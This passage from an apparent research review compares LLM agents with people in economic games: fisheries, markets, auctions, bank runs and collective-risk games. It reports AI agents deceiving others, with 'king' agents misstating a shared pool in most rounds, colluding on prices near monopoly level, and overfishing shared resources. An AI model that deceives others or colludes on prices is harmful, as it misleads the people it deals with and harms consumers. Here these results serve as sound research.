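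Bin Tareaf found a similar contrast between the start and the end of a public goods game that closely follows Fehr and Gächter's. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed within 10 percentage points of the human benchmark of 50%. In the last round, none came within 10 points of the human 15%. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, as Teo's models did on average, and three contributed the same amount throughout. Only Qwen3 32B's contributions fell, from a starting level of 15%.

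Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that followed a conditional-cooperation rule based on human experiments. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which was closer to human behavior than the language models came. The option to punish, which usually raises contributions among people, lowered the final contributions of four of the nine language models he could compare, in one case by 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on punishment.

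A researcher who stopped after the first round would have judged most of these models good substitutes for people. But matching the human average doesn't show that a model behaves as people do, even in the same game. Before using a model to predict how people would react to a new rule or a different network, researchers need to check that it reproduces a change they have already measured in people.

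## Games with shared resources, prices and bank deposits

In a fishery, a market or a bank, players' choices determine what they can earn later, so a small difference in behaviour can grow into a large difference in outcome.

### A lake that five agents share

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, in 2024. It is a common-pool resource game in which agents share, for example, a lake of fish for up to 12 months. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to take, and then the agents see one another's harvests and discuss what to do. In the version of the rules that *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out, the lake holds up to 100 units, whatever remains after the harvest doubles, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If S is the stock at the start of a month and H is the total harvest, the next month starts with

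S′ = min(100, 2(S − H)).

Five agents can each take 10 units a month indefinitely. If each takes 11, the lake holds 100, 90, 70 and 30 units at the start of successive months, and the fourth harvest empties it. One extra unit per agent is enough to cause this because the shortfall doubles each month and the next harvest adds to it.

In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues found that most models overfished heavily and often emptied the stock in the first month. No model kept the stock alive for the full year in more than 54% of its runs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models sustained the stock more often. The GovSim study compared models only with one another, so a collapse is a failure by the group but not necessarily a departure from human play. The closest human comparison is the apple-picking game of Chacon-Chamorro and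 colleagues, in which people preserved more trees than GPT-4 did.

Newer models still overfish. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents needed seven units a round, and an agent that could not cover a shortfall from its savings had to leave for good. The lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, but only 52.5% of the 40 runs lasted 12 rounds without any agent having to leave. This standard is stricter than Piatti and colleagues'. At least one agent was still fishing at the end in 72.5% of runs.

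Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. With a full lake, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. The increase was statistically significant before correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211).

When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five, self-government raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents proposed laws that would expel a member but rarely passed them. Across all lake sizes, laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 1.6% of the time. When Rehm replayed one such law under controlled conditions, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% if the removal would only happen in a later round.

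Extended reasoning and a shared treasury of 100 units at the start each raised success in the shrunken lake to 27.5%. All eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five agents by redistributing the money.

### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied what happens when one agent has more power than the others. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, but never exceeds that amount. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In a final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

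The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs per cell, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

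The high survival rates under equal power are more likely due to the payoffs than to progress since GovSim, because three of the five models that always survived date from 2024. An agent that takes $3 from Borah's pool earns $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains, so it gains only 25 cents. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing that month.

Kings who could announce the pool misstated it in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models understated it, which encouraged the others to take less.

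Borah's design comes from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), so the models can be compared with 19 human kings. The human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o took $17.40, o3 $12.60, GPT-5 $25.80, Llama 3.3 70B $60.00 and GPT-4o mini $72.60. GPT-4o's match with the human average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human kings played a single round and lost money by holding back, while GPT-4o had eleven more rounds in which it could gain from a healthy pool.

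The human figures also need checking. Borah reports that the other three players left $13.41 in the pool before the king moved, less than the king supposedly took. The models' figures add up only if this column shows how much of a permitted $30 each player left. On that reading, the human kings had about $70 available and took roughly a quarter of it, while GPT-4o mini took 96%.

### Forecasts that move the price

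Markets offer better human data. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated an experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues (2009) in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they come. The forecasts themselves set the price. If p̄ is the average forecast, the price is, apart from a little random noise,

p = (20/21)(p̄ + 3) with positive feedback, and

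p = (20/21)(123 − p̄) with negative feedback.

Both markets are in equilibrium at a price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second. The first resembles a stock market, where optimism pushes prices up, so a high forecast nearly comes true. The second resembles farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price.

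The researchers queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2024, and both reproduced the main contrast. People expected about two-thirds of the latest price change to continue under positive feedback and ignored trends under negative feedback. GPT-4's forecasts were similar, while GPT-3.5 followed upward and downward trends more strongly than people did. Under negative feedback, people reached the equilibrium within about 10 rounds, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25.

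Individual agents varied less than people did, which is unsurprising because the six agents in each market were copies of one model. With positive feedback, human forecasters fell into two groups, one that started from the last price and one that gradually adjusted its earlier forecasts. Among the models, no distinct group started from the last price. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similarly narrow spread in their prisoner's dilemma on a lattice.

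GPT-4's resemblance to people also depended on how many of its own earlier answers the researchers let it reread. All agents saw the full price history, but GPT-4's behavior stabilized only when it could also reread three or more of its answers, and never when it could reread just one.

### Bubbles

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which people regularly produce bubbles. An asset pays 3 a round and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Six participants forecast the next round's price, and today's price is (p̄ + 3)/1.05, where p̄ is their average forecast. In the human experiment by Hommes and colleagues (2008), five of six groups formed a bubble, meaning that the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

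*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models form fewer bubbles than people. Saxena and colleagues later tested 15 models and found that some form more bubbles than people and others form fewer. The table shows eight of these models in markets where all six agents run on the same model.

| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average price above true value | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
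|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 26% | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3 14B a good match for people on the size and frequency of bubbles, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast and took more than twice as long to deflate. o3's bubbles burst about as quickly as people's, but o3 could identify the original experiment from the instructions, so memory may have helped it.

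The researchers suggest that a bubble needs forecasters that can extrapolate a trend but don't work out the true value. Consistent with this, Qwen3 14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, forecast exactly 60 in every round.

That stability disappeared when the researchers put Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini among five Qwen3 14B agents. The added model first forecast 60 but then followed the upward trend, because forecasts of 60 earned little while the price was climbing. In markets with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models form bubbles among their own copies. A model's behaviour among its own copies is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a market with several kinds of agent.

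### Traders who wait too long

In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a buyer and a seller trade when their prices meet. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in such a market approach the equilibrium price even though each knows only their own price limit. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated his experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium, six pairs trade at $2.00.

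The spread in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The models' figures are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
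| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved steadily towards the equilibrium, as people do. Most agents improved on the standing offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, and many of its agents had not traded when the round ended after 300 turns. Holding out for another cent is a poor way to maximise profit, because a buyer with a limit of $3.25 who could have paid $2.00 loses $1.25 by not trading. But the instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size, and a trader who knew the cap might have traded sooner.

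### Two sellers and a price war that neither wants

With only two sellers, prices may be too high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was a machine. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits.

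With a unit cost of 1, the study's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, of about 1.93. Agents whose prompt reminded them that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average by the end. Agents whose prompt stressed profit instead charged substantially more and earned profits near the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

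To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The plans therefore influenced the prices.

The experiment had no human players, so it shows a departure from the competitive equilibrium, not from human pricing. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted, people colluded less when future profits counted for less, but the agents' average price stayed at 1.69 when the prompt said that earlier profit is always better than later profit. However, a sentence in a prompt may be a weaker incentive than a real change in payoffs.

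Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices among models as evidence of collusion, because their traders missed the competitive price without any sign of colluding. The warning applies less to the two sellers, whose prices were consistently too high and responded to concerns about a price war. In the auction, GPT-5.4's average price was above the competitive price of $2.00 in one round and below it in three.

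### Bank runs

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether agents can keep a sound bank from failing. Over 12 rounds, 15 depositors decide whether to stay or withdraw. The bank covers withdrawals first with cash, then by selling assets at a discount. If everyone stays, everyone gains, but a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does better by withdrawing first.

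In a second setting, eight lenders each choose whether to demand repayment or extend a loan before the borrower's investments pay out. In a third, 15 backers must pledge a total of 14 units before a deadline, or the project fails and they get their money back.

The researchers ran seven models (two from OpenAI and one each from the Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families), with five runs per model and condition. They compared a baseline without communication with three kinds of binding commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder pays agents to commit. In the second, the same party asks agents to commit without pay, and they can cancel with one round's notice. In the third, the depositors, lenders or backers form their own coalition. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

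| Setting | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, central | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 23 | 54 | 71 | 74 |
| Loans | 17 | 51 | 63 | 57 |
| Crowdfunding | 77 | 97 | 86 | 86 |

Fu and colleagues chose conditions under which the bank could either survive or fail, so the 77% failure rate does not predict how often real banks would fail. But the high failure rate was not limited to those conditions. When they made conditions more favourable for four of the models, only 3 of 20 banks survived without commitments.

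The way the program turned answers into actions may have made bank runs more likely. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the program used that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor who states 10% in each of 12 rounds has a 72% chance of withdrawing at least once, whereas a person with the same slight worry might have stayed throughout. The experiment had no human group, so it can't show whether the models withdraw more readily than people.

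Runs succeeded more often when agents committed funds early. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Models that commit early may also be less inclined to withdraw, so early commitment may not have caused the difference.

Fu and colleagues conclude that communication works better than payment, but their paid scheme differed from the others in several ways. The promised payments counted as debts of the bank, and agents could not withdraw from a commitment once they had accepted it. The broader finding that binding commitments help agrees with Tewolde and colleagues' results for contracts.

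### Does complexity widen the gap?

Outcomes in these games are a poor measure of how far behaviour has moved, even though the failures look more dramatic than in a dictator game. In the lake game, taking 11 units instead of 10 is a small change in behaviour, but it makes the lake collapse in the fourth month instead of surviving permanently. In the double auction, GPT-5.4 mini's prices were more than three times as spread out as people's, but its traders still captured 91% of the possible gains.

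Few studies vary complexity while keeping the model and the prompt fixed, and Borah's comes closest. GPT-5 survived every run when power was equal but none when there was a king, with the same pool and regrowth rule in both cases. But a king makes power unequal as well as adding complexity, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A model's performance also does not fall steadily as games become more complex. Without commitments, the DeepSeek model saved the bank in all five runs but failed with the loans in all five, while the Claude model never saved the bank but succeeded with the loans three times. GPT-5 mini stayed close to the textbook solution in both a simple game and a complex one. It offered 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game and forecast almost exactly 60 in the asset market when it played with copies of itself.

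Where human data exist, models' departures from human behavior differ between one-shot games and markets more clearly in kind than in size. In one-shot games, models differ from people mainly in how much they give, while in markets they differ in timing. Their bubbles grow too fast and deflate too slowly, and their traders wait until the round is over. Data on how much people give in a dictator game would not reveal either problem.

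### Calculation, aims and expectations

A group may empty its shared pool because it miscalculates or because it values immediate gain over survival. Borah tested the first possibility by asking six models 50 questions on each of four skills. All six calculated the pool's regrowth almost perfectly, and they chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain in 92% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o mini also identified a sustainable amount to take every time, but it emptied the pool almost at once when it played as king.

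Selfishness doesn't explain this either, because a king earns more over the whole game by taking less. Suppose the other three players take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes $72 earns about $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $20 and leaves $60, which doubles to a full pool, so repeating this for 12 rounds earns $240. GPT-4o mini wrote that it was maximising its payoff but gave up about nine-tenths of what it could have earned. It could do the calculation when asked but did not use it when choosing how much to take.

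The votes in Rehm's fishery point to the agents' aims rather than poor arithmetic. In a separate test, he kept the law and the state of the lake fixed and added a short note to the ballot. The share of agents that approved their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note, which poor arithmetic can't explain because the facts about the lake never changed. But these aims can hardly be stable preferences of the model, since one sentence can reverse them.

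Withdrawing is the correct choice for a depositor who cares only about money and expects the others to leave, so a bank run can happen without anyone making a mistake or having an unusual aim. Preventing one requires changing that expectation. In one run of the game with unpaid commitments, a Claude depositor that had not committed itself noted that others had committed 5.6 units and nobody had withdrawn, and it put its own chance of withdrawing at 5%.

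## Mixed groups, and what happens when higher earners are copied

Many groups in earlier experiments were copies of one model with the same instructions, but deployed agents will often meet agents unlike themselves. Members of a mixed group can run on different models or have different instructions. Even agents with the same model and instructions can differ, because chance or experience has given them different habits. These differences matter more if people replace low-earning agents with higher-earning ones, because the make-up of the population then changes.

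### A shared target at eleven levels of risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran 3,950 collective-risk games, testing one model from each of five developers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. The game had the usual six players with 40 units each and a target of 120, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units and then sees what the others gave. The researchers varied p, the probability that players lose what they have kept if the group misses the target.

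A group that collects exactly 120 units leaves its members with 20 each on average. If the group gives nothing, each member keeps 40 units unless the loss occurs, so the average payoff is 40(1 − p), where p is the probability of the loss. Reaching the target therefore leaves members better off on average only if 20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

The risk level also determines whether reaching the target can be an equilibrium. Suppose the group is on course for exactly 120 and one player's share is x. If that player gives nothing, the group fails and the player expects 40(1 − p) instead of 40 − x. Paying is at least as good only if x ≤ 40p. At a risk of 30%, nobody would pay more than 12 units, so six players would raise at most 72. They can reach 120 only if the risk is at least 50%. Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at every risk level, because no player can raise 120 alone.

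Groups of six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average amount each player gave, out of 40 units. The last two columns cover all risk levels, and the loss is relative to the best average earnings a group could achieve.

| Model | Given at zero risk | Given at 10% risk | Given at 90% risk | Groups reaching target | Earnings lost |
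|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

People respond to the size of the risk. In the 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues that introduced the game, half of the human groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Four of the five models gave almost the same amount at every risk above zero, and Grok's giving did not rise steadily with the risk.

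Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, where a contribution costs the player money and benefits nobody. Strong risk aversion can't explain this, though it could explain giving at a 10% risk, where a cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40.

The models played very differently, which the success rates don't show. Grok's groups passed the 120-unit target in the seventh round on average, and each member then gave another 13 units that the group didn't need. Qwen's agents gave 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then 95% of them gave nothing in the last round. Every Qwen group would have succeeded if its members had given 2 units again.

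### Hints, goals and scripted partners

The standard prompt referred to a "climate account" and a "disaster", and hinted twice at an equal split. Deleting the hints did not lower any model's contributions. Qwen's nearly doubled, from 18.4 units to 34.7, so its groups always reached the target but earned about half as much as before. Most of the contributions made at zero risk also persisted under neutral wording.

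The main change came when the researchers added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered to it. At zero risk, contributions then fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen. Grok still gave 36.7. The original zero-risk result is therefore better evidence of what most of these models assume when no goal is stated than of an inability to recognise a pointless payment.

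Stating the goal did not make most models weigh the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at a 10% risk (7.7 units) to the fair share at 90% (20.1 units). Yet when the researchers asked in separate calls which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. Borah's agents similarly took amounts that did not match the calculations they could do.

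Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five simple programs. In some games the programs always gave 0, so the target was out of reach, and in others they always gave 4, so the group would succeed without the model's help. The best choice in both cases was to give nothing, but no model did so in any of these 500 games. In another 500, the programs gave 2 units every round or copied the group average, which had the same effect. The model's best choice was then to give nothing if the risk was below one half and 20 units if it was above. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games, always by giving the fair share of 20 units.

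An agent that doesn't know its partners are programs may have good reason to contribute at first, but contributions made after the result is certain are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen gave another 8 to 12 units and Grok another 11 to 16. Some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total.

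The models responded to their partners. In the games with programs that always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok contributed. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player that always chose the best response.

### One missing payment

The mixed groups of six agents combined two models in every possible split, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. A single Qwen agent made most groups of fair-sharers fail.

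| Model | Six agents of this model | Five, plus one Qwen | One, plus five Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

(The figures are the percentage of groups that reached the target.)

If six players each give 2 units a round, the pool holds 108 units after nine rounds and needs 2 more from each player to reach 120. In that position, Qwen gave nothing in 92% of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1%. If one player gives nothing, the pool ends at 118 and the whole group faces the loss. Claude's agents tended to give slightly more than their share, which can cover a missing payment. For example, if five players give 21 units each in total and the sixth gives 18, the pool reaches 123.

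Of the 323 mixed groups that included a Qwen agent and failed, 298 would have reached the target if the agent's last-round zeros had been 2s and every other choice had stayed the same.

Agents give less when their partners are generous. Luna gave about 19 units when grouped with five agents of another model, but only 10.5 with five Grok agents. Gemini and Claude gave 14.6 and 16.1 with five Grok agents, mainly because they stopped giving once the group reached the target. Because of its generosity, Grok earned less than its partners in every pairing.

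Mixing models therefore helps a group when one model's surplus covers another's shortfall, and harms it when the group needs every payment. Neither effect can be predicted from a model's success with copies of itself. Gemini, for example, succeeded in every self-play game but left no surplus to cover a partner that paid less.

### Copying whoever earns more

Researchers use payoff-biased imitation to model what happens when people switch to more successful agents. An agent compares its earnings with those of another agent picked at random and copies it with probability

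P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))).

Here π stands for earnings, and β sets how strongly a difference in earnings affects the choice.

Huynh and colleagues put the earnings from their games into this formula, with β = 1, and simulated populations of 6 and 30 agents playing in groups of six. Suppose the risk is 90% and one agent runs on Qwen while the rest run on Gemini. In the actual games with one Qwen and five Gemini agents, Qwen's expected earnings were 9.52 units and Gemini's were 9.16. All six did badly because the group often failed, but Qwen did slightly better because it had given less.

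In a population of six, everyone belongs to that one group. A Gemini agent that compares itself with the Qwen agent switches to Qwen with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36)), or 59%. If it switches, it copies the agent that caused the failure, although all six would have kept 20 units if they had all run on Gemini.

In a population of 30, a Gemini agent meets the lone Qwen agent in 5 of 29 cases. Otherwise it plays only with other Gemini agents and keeps 20 units, so it earns about 18.1 on average. The Qwen agent still earns 9.52, and the chance that a Gemini agent copies the Qwen agent falls to about 0.02%.

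Within a single group, whoever gives less earns more, whether or not the group succeeds, so selection in a population of six rewards giving less than the others. In a larger population, agents that make their own groups fail also compete with members of groups that succeeded.

The full simulation included all five models. It assumed that new models arrive rarely, so the whole population nearly always uses a single model. In a population of six, that model was Qwen 89% of the time at a 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At the highest risk, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In the population of 30, the single model was Gemini almost all the time at risks of 50% and 90%. The winner changed from Qwen to Gemini at a population of only seven or eight.

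At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations because players lose little when their group fails. A player who has given 18 units to a failed group has a 90% chance of keeping the other 22, for an expected payoff of 19.8. That is almost as much as the 20 units that a fair-sharer keeps when the group succeeds. Gemini's agents give 20, so their expected payoff when the group fails is only 18. Both expected payoffs are far below the 36 units per player if nobody contributed.

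Which models win also depends on the prompt. Much of Qwen's advantage comes from agents that give nothing in the last round, and the share of its agents that did so ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the wording.

### Selfish and collective strategies in groups of up to 256

Querying every agent in every round requires a lot of computation in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short computer program. The program uses the history of the game to determine whether to cooperate, so it can react to other players, but the model can't revise the strategy during play.

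The researchers collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In half of the instructions they requested a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and in the other half a selfish one. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each, in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in each round.

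The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The second was a simplified collective-risk game without a lottery, in which everyone received 2 units if at least half the group contributed, and those who didn't contribute kept 1 unit more. The third was a common-pool resource game in which players chose between restrained and intensive harvesting.

The researchers compared the instructions by running the strategies against every possible history in a four-player public goods game. Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%, compared with 67% and 9% for GPT and 39% and 14% for Gemini. In the resource game, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under the other three collective words, for all three models.

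They then varied the share of selfish strategies and measured welfare, the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible to the best. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT strategies collapsed when about 40% of the strategies were collective. Groups with a selfish GPT majority came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies were more likely to cooperate in the first round.

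Some selfish agents are useful in the threshold game, because only half the group needs to contribute and any further contribution is wasted. Groups did best when about half their strategies were collective, and all-collective groups contributed too much. But welfare fell quickly when selfish agents formed a clear majority, especially in large groups.

In the resource game, group size could matter more than the instruction. Gemini's strategies preserved the stock in groups of four, whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only 50% of the welfare scale, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. Mixing instructions therefore does the least harm where the group can succeed without everyone's restraint, and the most where cooperators stop cooperating once too few others do.

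Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of a higher-earning user. A user who switched received a new strategy of that type, not the higher earner's exact strategy. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
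| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Threshold | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups can protect cooperation because some consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users have collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four is all-collective, and its members earn enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 will practically never be all-collective by chance.

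The public goods result also reflects the multiplier, which was fixed at 2. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The larger groups therefore had a stronger incentive to free-ride as well as more members, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

It may seem contradictory that larger numbers favoured the fair-sharer in the collective-risk study and the selfish here. But Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups and kept the population at 512. More groups allow successful ones to stand out, and larger groups make each one more alike. (In coordination games, where nobody gains by undercutting the others, population size matters for different reasons.)

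Copying high earners does not always lead to selfish play. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, simulated users also moved to whichever model earned most, but cooperation became almost complete when agents could sign contracts or meet repeatedly. Willis and colleagues' agents also met repeatedly within a game, but they were anonymous and could not communicate.

### The imitation rule is an assumption

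Both simulations set β to 1, but its effect depends on the scale of earnings, which differs between them. Willis and colleagues scaled earnings to run from 0 to 1, so even a user with the lowest possible earnings who meets one with the highest switches only 73% of the time. In the collective-risk study, earnings run up to 40 units, and a gap of 5 units makes imitation more than 99% likely.

The results depend on the strength of selection, β. In the public goods game with groups of four, 53% of users had collective instructions when Willis and colleagues lowered β to 0.25, and 18% did when they raised it to 4. In the resource game with groups of four, the stronger selection left 12% of users with collective instructions, yet welfare was 94% because Gemini's selfish strategies, which preserve the stock in small groups, had taken over. In groups of 64, most users still had selfish instructions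 at every strength tested.

The collective-risk winners stayed the same when β rose to 10. When β was 0.1, no model dominated the population of six, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly replaced Qwen as the most common model at risks of 50% and 90%. Neither study tested whether real users choose agents this way. Willis and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

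*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, that used a different rule. Twelve agents running on the same model decided how much to give one another over 12 rounds. The half that earned more then survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

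Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, declined among GPT-4o agents, and often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents punished sparingly and earned somewhat more, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

These models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date. The experiment is still useful because the same selection rule raised cooperation in one model and lowered it in another. Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompt told agents to maximise their units, so the results don't show what the models would have aimed for on their own.

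### Altruists and egoists at the same lake

Agents can also respond to others' success without copying anyone. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents fished from a lake without being told how catches and regrowth were calculated. Each agent started with a short principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". Agents saw what others had earned, could punish them, and voted each round on a shared rule. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

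The researchers first tested simple programs that copied high earners. When the fish regrew slowly, altruistic populations lasted longest. When the fish regrew quickly, mixed populations lasted longest, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of strategies to copy. The cause is uncertain, because the paper describes altruists as punishing more but lists settings under which they punish much less than the selfish programs.

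The language models showed only part of this pattern. With slow regrowth, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started with altruistic principles, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their principles. With fast regrowth, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started with selfish principles, because altruists sometimes caught too little to survive. Starting with a mix of principles was not consistently the best. The agents tended to stick to their initial principles, so they benefited less from variety than programs that copied one another.

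With fast regrowth, the choice among seven models explained 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix of altruistic and selfish principles explained 2%. Brief instructions mattered much less here than in the strategies of Willis and colleagues, perhaps because these agents could revise their principles every round.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups that could vote but not see others' success lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Groups that could see it but not vote lasted 17.6, and those that could do neither lasted 16.2. The overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for groups that could do both. Seeing who earned most therefore seems to have shortened survival when agents could vote on a rule. The researchers suggest that agents follow short-term winners, who may be overfishing.

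### When it helps to act differently

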